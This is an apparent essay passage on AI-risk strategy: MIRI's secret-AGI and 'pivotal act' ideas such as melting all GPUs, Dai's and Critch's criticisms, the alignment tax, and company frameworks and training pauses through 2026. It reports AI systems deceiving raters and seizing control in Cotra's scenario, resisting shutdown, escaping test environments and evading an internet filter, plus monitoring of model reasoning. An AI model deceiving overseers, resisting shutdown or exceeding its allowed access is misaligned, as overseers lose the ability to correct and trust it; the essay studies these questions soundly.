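One part of the scenario still holds, namely that the state may not know what a project has achieved. A data centre is visible from the road, but outsiders cannot tell whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that could replace the company's own researchers.

Kokotajlo's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that a leading company might build AGI and keep it from the public while using it to speed up its own research. Too few people would then be able to find out whether it was aligned, and those who controlled it would gain enormous power. This is the basement scenario on a much larger scale. The company already has the hardware that Yudkowsky's AI would have had to steal, and it can put the AI to work on AI research without selling it to anyone.

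Companies have internal models stronger than their products. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days from 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company itself decided to pause and when to resume.

Few laws cover companies' internal AI models, and California's rules reach them mainly through summaries that the companies write themselves. Inspectors who rely on these summaries learn only what the company has understood and is willing to write down. The assumption that states would stay passive therefore depends a great deal on how far the most capable internal model is ahead of the best public one. Officials can judge progress by trying the products if the gap is a few weeks. But if it grew to a year during which AI did most of the research, internal progress could surprise even officials who were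 well informed about every public model.

Total secrecy is less likely. Hundreds of employees would know something, and so might a few security officials and foreign spies. A state could then be aware of the system through one of its agencies, while its legislators and safety inspectors were not. The agency might keep the secret if it wanted to use the system first.

### Dai's criticism of speed and secrecy

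Wei Dai had opposed MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI since 2004. In 2025 he returned to the subject in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, partly because he thought that the companies now racing to build superintelligence were repeating the same mistakes. MIRI's defenders could say that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth a try. Dai replied that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, for five reasons:

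- it relied on MIRI's own new and controversial ideas about the nature of morality;
- a small team could not be confident of finding every hidden safety problem, so it would either never dare to switch the AI on or be reckless to do so;
- success would have given a few people the power to remake or destroy the world;
- most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with this if it had known;
- the plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get a hearing.

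The second reason is the most relevant to secrecy. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have published proofs that a code is secure, and years later someone has found that the proof rested on a false assumption. Those codes were simpler than an AI, and anyone could examine them. He wanted thousands of researchers to study a design for years before anyone used it, which a team that depended on speed and secrecy could not allow.

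Byrnes disagreed with Dai, partly as devil's advocate. He thought Dai had conflated MIRI's attempt to build an AI with Yudkowsky's public warnings about AI. The warnings may have drawn people into the field, but he doubted that anybody founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since DeepMind's founders probably did not see MIRI as a serious competitor. Byrnes accepted that Dai's other four points described terrible features of the situation, but he thought every realistic project would share them. A large international laboratory would also have to guess about morality, miss hidden problems and give a few people great power. MIRI's plan was supposed to be very bad but still better than the alternatives, so listing its faults could not refute it.

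Oliver Habryka questioned whether this had been the plan. In about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, he had mostly seen them trying to make technical progress, build a public field of research, and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. Others responded by citing Yudkowsky's video and writings from 2001. Both sides may be right about different years. Habryka allowed that the plan might have had more influence during the years of secrecy, which he understood less well.

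Another participant thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, a group with a real solution might be right to go first. Dai distrusted this reasoning because people tend to see themselves as careful and everyone else as reckless. The leaders of several rival companies could all accept the same argument and race each other.

The argument still depends on what governments can do, even though Dai did not object that one might have stopped MIRI. Byrnes wrote that if a project paused to wait for the world's agreement, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. That is true only if no state or group of states can stop the other builder. Dai's preferred alternative depends on states even more. He had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional intelligence, and delaying all serious AI work until they were old enough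 to help. Probably only governments could hold back every AI project for the twenty years or more those children would need to grow up.

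## Pivotal acts: using one aligned AI to stop all others

The limited AI that MIRI turned to around 2015 or 2016 was meant only to stop everyone else from building an AI that could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky called such an action a pivotal act. His case for it depended on a premise about states that he seldom defended at length.

### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" on Arbital, a website where he and others explained mathematics and AI alignment. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes his entry, which defines it as an act that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, people use the term for an action that ends the race to build dangerous AI, or at least makes survival far more likely.

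He illustrates the idea with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are catastrophic, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. A card that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent, or slowed the dealing by 1 per cent, would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would go on much as before.

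Many impressive achievements fail this test. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended. He saw no way for the proof to save anyone, because it would not stop anybody from building a more dangerous system.

An act can be pivotal without solving alignment. Suppose an AI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have more than 800 years to think for every month that passed outside.

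Yudkowsky kept the definition of a pivotal act strict because he expected researchers to stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to do. Someone might write a paper on unemployed truck drivers and call it AI safety by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries have arms races. He ruled out any argument that relied on a large common good, such as friendship between nations, to which thousands of other things also contribute.

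This rule also excludes most of what diplomats and officials do, because a treaty usually comes out of many small contributions, none of which is decisive on its own. Anyone who ranks projects by Yudkowsky's standard will therefore put most policy work near the bottom, even if they don't have a low opinion of governments.

A pivotal act also differs from permanent rule by an AI. In a strategy update, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to improve its judgement and work out what it wanted. Before that, somebody had to end the acute risk period, the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity. MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to settle the best possible future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. The AI would therefore perform only the pivotal act and leave people to decide the long-term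 future. However, a group that had just overruled every government on Earth might not hand that decision back.

### Why the example is melting chips

The usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. An aligned AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves and spread through the open air. They would melt every GPU they found and do nothing else.

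Yudkowsky offered this only as an illustration. In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that the machines would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to cope with the whole messy outdoor world, and that a better act existed. But he said every act strong enough to work was outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. So he chose an example that was about as powerful and shocking as the act he had in mind, and that he could truthfully say he did not plan to carry out.

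He did not say what the better act was. This makes his proposal hard to judge, because outsiders can test only the example he gave in its place.

### The argument and its premise about states

The argument has four steps:

- AI will keep improving until several groups can build a system that destroys humanity, and at least one of them will be careless enough to do it;
- no company, group of companies or coalition of states will hold all of them back for long;
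- an aligned AI with limited abilities could hold them back;
- a careful group should therefore build that AI first and use it before the others catch up.

Rohin Shah (2022) summarizes this in his newsletter as the view that, once AGI exists, either someone uses it for a pivotal act or a careless actor destroys the world.

MIRI's 2017 update moves from the need to end the acute risk period to the need for a "risk-mitigating technology" without discussing whether a treaty could do the same. It does allow that states might help build AGI, which it says could come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational project. A footnote adds that less likely routes to a good outcome also deserve some resources, but the main plan does not include governments ordering people to stop building AGI.

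Yudkowsky was more explicit in an online question session in September 2021. When a participant asked whether his gloom was mainly about technical problems or about getting people to cooperate, he answered that it was technical. Even in a much better social situation, he said, "a handful of major governments who aren't willing to start nuclear wars" could do nothing to stop someone else from building AGI three months to two years later.

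The participant objected that this sounded like a failure of cooperation on a very large scale. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that Earth was never going to do that. He was treating the weakness of states as a fixed fact, which left only the engineering to discuss.

He did not expect states to be entirely passive. In one of his scenarios, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code for an AGI. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies. He thought security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that running stolen AGI code was as bad as launching a full nuclear attack, but he doubted this would work in real life.

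Yudkowsky was also unsure whether anyone should attract more attention from such officials. If the public became afraid of AI, he expected opportunists in government to conclude that their own country must build AGI first. This was a good forecast of much American policy in 2025 and 2026. Because he thought governments might notice AI and then make things worse, the premise behind the pivotal act differs slightly from the passivity assumption.

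Yudkowsky's fullest statement is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism he published in 2022. Because GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving, he expected five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He thought that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

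That last clause gives a condition under which states could succeed. Yudkowsky treated it as out of reach in 2022, but a year later he called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, which would meet much of it. People do own GPUs all over the world, as he said, but a leading model still needs a large data centre, so for now a state can control the most dangerous projects without finding every chip. His argument gets stronger if building a lethal system becomes cheap enough for small groups.

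### What Ngo and Yudkowsky said about governments

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, challenged the premise. Near the end of the second day of his conversation with Yudkowsky, he proposed two pivotal acts that would work through governments. In the first, AI would monitor every possible AGI project so well that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each worrying that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten the most important leaders into restricting progress.

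Yudkowsky rejected both monitoring and persuading leaders. He argued that monitoring was not feasible given how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy", and that the amount countries would accept could not prevent disaster once the knowledge had spread. He also argued that the AI would contribute little to monitoring, so people could start now without it, though he immediately asked readers not to try because it would backfire. He thought that arguments compelling enough to persuade leaders would amount to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst skill to give an AI that might be misaligned.

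A reasonable answer to his question about monitoring is that two countries might want an agreement but have no way to check how each other's chips are being used without exposing military or commercial secrets. Inventing a way is a technical problem that AI might help solve. His answer on persuasion conflates manipulation, such as an AI choosing its words to sway a particular president, with ordinary evidence, such as a dangerous behaviour that each country's scientists could reproduce in their own laboratories. But Yudkowsky had a point, since developers who trained an AI to change leaders' minds might well get one that manipulates those leaders.

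The two men then dropped the subject. Ngo said he had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics, which was also more sensitive to discuss in public. The whole strategy depended on this premise, but it received only a few lines in a conversation that lasted hours over two days. Ngo had already complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default".

The disagreement came up again in the same discussions when Yudkowsky cited COVID-19 as an example of general government failure. Ngo replied that the pandemic also showed how wary people are of new technology, so serious opposition to AI might affect what happened. One reader objected that such a wary world would not allow gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. In the American ballots of November 2026, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere, which fits Ngo's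 view better, though local opposition to a building is still far from a government stopping a training run.

### The research that followed from the argument

In 2017 MIRI described what it wanted as "minimal aligned AGI". The phrase confused people, so MIRI added a note explaining that it meant an aligned AGI with the fewest abilities needed to do the job, not one that was only just aligned. Developers were still supposed to put enormous effort into safety.

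The system could not be too weak, however. *AGI Ruin* compares a harmless AI to a sponge, which is very safe but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky maintained that no AI could perform a pivotal act without being clever enough to be dangerous. He thought that if people could stop other AIs with a safe system, they could probably do so already.

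The researchers therefore had to make a dangerous machine do one thing and leave everything else alone. Yudkowsky told Ngo that about 98 per cent of the first workable solution would consist of the AI not thinking about unnecessary topics. An AI that designed tiny machines, for example, would not need to understand its operators' psychology. He thought a system that spent even 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

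However, training an AI in one ability also gives it related ones. In Yudkowsky's example, engineers can build an AI that refuses to drive blue cars, but they can't train one to drive red cars expertly without also making it able to drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI that is good enough at engineering might acquire much of what it needs to outwit people.

Nate Soares explained why it is also hard to build an AI that lets people switch it off. He compared a good plan to a laser that hits a distant target through fog and mirrors because it keeps refocusing and correcting its aim. A person who reaches for the off switch is one more obstacle to the plan. The designers want the AI to overcome every obstacle except that one, which Soares called a very unnatural thing to ask for.

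A related problem listed on Arbital is that the first AGI should probably not improve itself as fast as possible, but rapid self-improvement helps with almost any goal. Designers would have to find a way to remove the incentive to do so.

All of this had to work on what Yudkowsky called the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failure, but if an AI strong enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody is left to correct the mistake. He expected some problems, such as an AI that appears aligned to deceive its makers, to emerge only in systems already close to that level. His standard was otherwise low, and he would have accepted an AGI that performed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

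Ngo suggested having the AI do alignment research instead, faster than people can. He expected AI to become much better than people at understanding the world before it became much better at seeking power. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a more dangerous task than building tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Many researchers have since sided with Ngo, and the leading companies already use AI for a growing part of their research.

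### Which research goals keep their value if states act

Even if states stopped every unauthorised project, developers would still have to get things right on the first try. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky separates the time limit from the single try and says that either would be a terrible problem without the other. A government can remove the time limit, but someone will eventually have to switch on the first system that could kill everybody, even if fifty years later in a public laboratory, and there will be no second try after a fatal mistake.

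Research on shutdown would become more useful, because an inspector who orders a company to turn off a model needs the model to comply. Methods for limiting an AI to one task would also remain useful. A government that had banned general systems might still want an AI that designs medicines and can do little else.

If the law restrained rival developers, an aligned AI would no longer need to be powerful enough to stop them. In Yudkowsky's argument, weak, safe systems are useless only because a rival will soon build a strong one. Without that threat, weak systems would be good enough, and researchers could spend decades working on ones that couldn't threaten anyone. The single project with a long lead and strict secrecy would also lose its purpose, and its secrecy would hinder inspectors.

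So most of the technical problems were worth studying whatever states did. What people assumed about states mattered more for deciding how powerful the AI had to be, who should build it, and how soon.

### Critch on the harm done by the intention

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had earlier worked at MIRI, published two essays against this way of thinking. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* is about people he knew who argued, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously, that an aligned AGI team should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. He thought their arguments were flawed and that the conclusion harmed any institution that adopted it.

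A laboratory's plan to disable its competitors, even without violence, can do harm years before anyone could carry it out. It gives the competitors a reason to hurry, hide their progress and keep their safety research to themselves, and it gives governments a reason to treat the laboratory as a threat. The laboratory's own staff will start to wonder who will control the AI. A group that expects conflict can therefore create the hostility that was supposed to justify its plan.

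Yudkowsky accepted a version of this. At Critch's prompting, he added a preface to his 2021 question session saying that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not try it. He thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

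A defender of pivotal acts could reply that distrust is worth accepting if the alternative is extinction. MIRI said in 2017 that it was generally on good terms with the leading developers and meant to share insights with them, so the idea had not isolated it from every developer. Critch observed that successful AI laboratories did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. This suggests that the idea had done limited damage so far, but also that the people best placed to build the AI had not agreed to the plan.

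In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that humanity could instead change course through a "pivotal process" made up of many acts by many people and institutions. This would take more coordination than a single act, but it might be more feasible and would require taking less extreme risks. Chip controls, safety laws, inspections and agreements between companies might together end the acute risk period, although none of them could do it alone.

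A reader commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* went further and recommended dropping the term. The reader thought it nudged people towards heroic deeds, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer, and replaced a messy problem with a tidier one that was harder to solve. Air travel supports the point about heroic deeds, since it became safe through thousands of small improvements. But engineers made many of those improvements after crashes, and Yudkowsky's concern was a failure that no one would survive. Gradual improvement works only if the early failures are small or if the process stops the dangerous project before the first large failure.

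### Dai on the day after

Wei Dai objected in 2025 that burning all the GPUs would not work, because everyone would start building new ones and the race would restart the next day. He knew that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind but thought it probably had similar problems.

The tiny machines could stay in the air and destroy each new chip as it appeared. But then the AI would be policing the world's industry indefinitely, which is close to the permanent rule that a pivotal act was meant to avoid. The AI could instead destroy the chip factories. Advanced ones take years to build, so losing them would delay AI for much longer than a day. One contribution to the debate, *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, considers banning chip factories altogether. The contributor suspected that the whole argument amounted to considering dangerous solutions because nobody could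 find a safe one.

A delay helps only if somebody uses it, so a pivotal act needs a plan for the years that follow. When a participant in the 2021 session suggested stirring up public fear to slow AI down, Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years was for "if we all die at the end". The same question applies to a delay gained by melting chips. MIRI's 2017 update says little about who would be in charge in the years after a pivotal act.

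### States that treat chips as strategic assets

Yudkowsky discussed how to align the AI in far more detail than how states would react to it. By 2026 their reaction was easier to predict, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips for four years and the Pentagon was putting commercial AI on its classified networks. If every GPU in the country melted, officials would probably see it as an attack on the armed forces and on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of property. The United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, might each suspect the other.

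A government that learned of the plan beforehand could also seize the project, sabotage it or take the AI for itself. Secrecy might prevent this, but a group rich enough to build an AGI could hardly count on keeping the plan secret.

An AI able to melt every GPU might also be able to keep governments from retaliating, but it would then have to disable weapons and anticipate what commanders would do. That requires the kind of thinking about people that a minimal system was supposed to avoid. The stronger the expected reaction from states, the more capable the smallest sufficient AI has to be, and the harder it is to align. By Yudkowsky's standard for acceptable deaths, even a large war might be tolerable if humanity survived, though few governments would agree.

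The leading states could also approve the act in advance or carry it out themselves, which would remove most of the danger of war. But states that could agree on something so drastic could probably also agree to stop training dangerous models. They would then need the AI only against those who refused to join.

### The same end by agreement

The plainest statement of the premise about states is in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, which moved away from it. The update says that an international halt had seemed obviously difficult to make and enforce. Until recently, MIRI had therefore placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, even though technical progress had been slight.

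It had since become less hopeful about a technical solution, and the public reaction to AI in 2023 had made it more hopeful about governments. It now wanted the major powers to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it has since drafted a treaty to do this. If leaders would not agree yet, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. The update still refers to ending the acute risk period, so the goal was the same as in 2017.

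MIRI turned to policy work without having decided that states were competent. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. A plan can become the best option because the alternatives got worse, so the change is weaker evidence of new confidence in governments than it seems.

An agreement also has to last much longer than a single act. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather humanity enhanced its intelligence first, for instance by copying brains into computers, and left the problem to the smarter people who result. A reader of *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* had already guessed that MIRI counted brain emulation and intelligence enhancement among the technologies that could end the acute risk period. Neither is close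 to ready, and the halt would have to last until one of them was.

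## Safety methods cheap enough to adopt without regulation

MIRI wanted to stop careless rivals, while Christiano wanted to offer them a safety method so cheap that they would have little reason to refuse it. His approach doesn't require a world-changing machine, but it fits a weaker form of the passivity assumption, that no state will force developers to build aligned systems. If that is true, an aligned system has to cost about as little as an unaligned one, or a competitor will skip the extra work and get ahead.

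### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a company gives up by making an AI aligned rather than unaligned. The company spends money when it buys more computing power to check a model's behaviour, loses time when it postpones a release, and loses performance when its model refuses harmless requests.

Estimates of how much safety measures would delay an AI project vary widely. Yudkowsky suggested on Arbital in 2017 that a careful project, hurrying wherever it safely could, would take at least 50 per cent longer than a reckless one, or two years longer, whichever was less. No company could accept that delay alone and keep its lead if its rivals were a few months behind.

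Early experiments with language models suggested that alignment need not make a model less useful. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple ways of making a model more helpful and honest did not harm the performance of large models. The next year OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so the alignment tax was negative in this case. But these methods improve behaviour that customers can see. A customer cannot tell whether a model would behave differently if nobody were watching, so a company that spends money to find out gains few sales by doing so.

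Christiano had been writing about the cost of safety since at least 2015, when he argued in a blog post that solutions have a technical part and a social part, and that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. So mild public pressure might be enough to spread a method that added almost nothing to costs, while a method that multiplied costs by ten would need very strong coordination. In 2017 he listed competitiveness among the properties a solution should have, alongside security and the ability to keep working as AI improved. A year later he described a plausible unaligned system and set out to design an aligned one that could match it.

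In *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk to an effective altruism conference, Christiano (2020) organised his overview of the whole field around the alignment tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, he distinguished finding ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate, from reducing it by making AI methods easier to align. His own research was mostly about reducing it.

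Christiano did not expect states to stay passive. In his main scenario governments grow more concerned as AI improves, and in 2024 he joined the US government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Cheap methods are useful even to someone who expects regulation. A legislature will more readily require a measure that adds 5 per cent to costs than one that doubles them, and a country that fears falling behind its rivals will more readily enforce it. Research on making safety methods cheaper is therefore also a hedge against weak regulation, and a researcher's choice to do it is weak evidence of what they expect from governments.

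### When a company can pay alone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can train a new model by the ordinary method for $1 billion. A safe method adds 30 per cent to the cost and three months to the schedule. While the company is the only one selling a model of this quality, it earns $400 million a month. Once a competitor catches up, the one that released first earns $250 million a month and the other earns $150 million, because some customers do not switch. The model goes out of date twelve months after the ordinary method would have delivered it. The competitor uses the ordinary method unless a rule forbids it.

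| Company's situation | Sales ($ million) | Training cost ($ million) | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, ordinary method | 3,900 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Six-month lead, safe method | 2,700 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| One-month lead, ordinary method | 3,150 | 1,000 | 2,150 |
| One-month lead, safe method, competitor unbound | 1,350 | 1,300 | 50 |
| One-month lead, rule binds both | 3,150 | 1,300 | 1,850 |

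With a six-month lead, the company can use the safe method and still release first. Its profit falls by about half, but it has enough left to pay for another safe training run. If its owners accept the lower profit, it can cover the extra cost of the safe method without help.

If the company has a one-month lead, the three-month delay from using the safe method lets its competitor release two months earlier and take the better share of the market. The company makes a profit of only $50 million, far less than its next model will cost. If a rule makes both companies use the safe method, they both release this model and the next generation three months later, and the company loses only the extra $300 million in training costs. But the rule has to cover every serious competitor. If the competitor is in a country without such a rule, the company's profit is again $50 million.

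A company with a one-month lead that adopts the safe method alone loses $2.1 billion in profit, mostly because of the delay. The extra cost of training accounts for only $300 million. A method that takes more computing power but no more time is therefore much easier to adopt voluntarily. Delays also add up, so a company that starts six months ahead and gives up three months with each generation will be level with its competitor after two generations.

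### Scenarios built around one company

Two well-known pieces from 2022 describe the same situation in much more detail. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that trains a powerful model, Alex, by having people rate its work on many kinds of tasks. Alex learns that telling the raters what they want to hear gets the best ratings, even when it is false. It behaves well while people can correct it, but once they cannot, it has reason to take control of its ratings, by force if necessary.

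Cotra explicitly assumed that Magma and its rivals race to build the most powerful models they can, and do not stop before those models could defeat humanity. She also assumed that they make only a "naive" safety effort, working on everyday misbehaviour and taking only the most basic steps against a takeover. The assumption about racing rules out a state that makes Magma stop. But Cotra made a conditional argument about what would happen "without specific countermeasures", and she did not predict that nobody would adopt any. The naive effort is also roughly what a company would do if it funded only safety work that customers notice.

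A month later Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked how Magma, if it took the danger seriously, might align such a model. He called his method nearcasting, which means planning for AI that arrives in a world much like the present one. He assumed that Magma could build transformative AI within a year and would then have six months to two years before anyone else was likely to. Magma would use that time to give the model more accurate feedback, train it on unusual situations and have other AI systems look for its faults.

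Magma's time comes from its lead over its competitors, not from any law. In a companion piece, however, Karnofsky added an outside body to monitor AI projects and act against dangerous ones. This body could be anything from a private charity to an international agency backed by a treaty. Barnett's complaint about stories in which humanity is inattentive therefore applies more to Cotra's scenario than to Karnofsky's.

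The lead Karnofsky assumed now looks too long. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A real company in Magma's position would probably have less time than the shortest period Karnofsky considered. It would have to fit all of its safety work into that time or persuade somebody to hold its competitors back.

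### Plans A to D

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out four plans for different levels of political will to deal with misalignment, and the plans allow very different amounts of time.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enough governments to make a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | About ten years |
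| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead for American companies a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its lead on safety with little government help | Two to nine months |
| D | Ten to thirty employees of a leading company that does not take the problem seriously | Almost none beyond what the company would have taken anyway |

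Someone who fully accepts the passivity assumption will plan only for C and D, and will prioritize a low alignment tax. Under Plan A, developers could use a method that took five extra years. Under Plan D, the concerned employees have a small share of the company's computing power, and the company probably won't approve anything that delays a product.

Researchers can use the classification without settling how states will behave, by giving each plan a probability and asking which work would help in the most likely ones. The classification also separates a government's motive from the effect of its actions, since under Plan B officials may want a longer lead for reasons unrelated to alignment. The American chip controls are a partial example, because no rule requires companies to spend the extra time on safety.

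### Company frameworks in place of law

A voluntary safety framework is a company's published promise about what it will do when its models become dangerously capable. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar documents. Christiano welcomed the idea in 2023, partly because he thought companies with such policies would make effective regulation more likely.

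Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This committed it to accepting the alignment tax whatever its rivals did. The company dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

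The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

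The difference between the lists shows which measures Anthropic thinks it cannot take alone. One of its thresholds is an AI that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review. These measures are substantial but do not guarantee the same level of protection.

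A binding rule would spread the burden of safety across developers and also reduce the burden of some protections. Anthropic notes that if all developers were under a credible safety regime, they would not need to treat one another as threats to their models, so each could plan its security against fewer attackers.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now considered all such commitments worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic still publishes risk reports that outsiders can check. But a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome does not provide the assurance that a law would.

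OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar weakness. After the company revised it in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

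These documents have been more useful as drafts of laws than as replacements for them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, the governance centre that began at FHI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws now influence company frameworks too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit the California and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

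### OpenAI's pauses

The first serious test of a voluntary framework came in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different, unreleased model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

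OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The framework therefore had some effect, although the company had just been publicly embarrassed and had its own reasons to be careful.

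The episode also produced an unusually concrete figure for part of the alignment tax. OpenAI began monitoring its models' internal activity, visible reasoning and tool use, and sending suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that this monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI said its new security measures had also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

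A rich company can afford the twenty per cent cost, and OpenAI adopted the monitoring although no law required it. However, the figure covers only the cost of catching bad behaviour when models are run. Nobody knows how much it would cost to build a model that could be trusted without such monitoring.

OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic had written in its July policy that it had not yet seen one developer pause for safety while others moved ahead, but a small version of that situation arose within six weeks.

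OpenAI's other pause, in late September, followed a failure of the new precautions. An AI agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. In a report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

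OpenAI paused twice within a few months, first for two weeks and then for eleven days, and remained one of the leading developers. This is good evidence that a company can pause for weeks and stay competitive, but little evidence about pauses of months. Both times, OpenAI restarted while outsiders were still finding faults.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, although no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very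 substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are so close together.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed about the effect of the six-week pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that their forecasting model put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimated delay was much shorter than the pause because Anthropic's research continued. Its staff and existing models could keep looking for better training methods, and the new model would benefit from whatever they found.

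Anthropic's other experiment may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that if this rule applied throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expected to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that where a company puts a delay matters more than its length, since a wait between generations slows the process by which AI improves AI.

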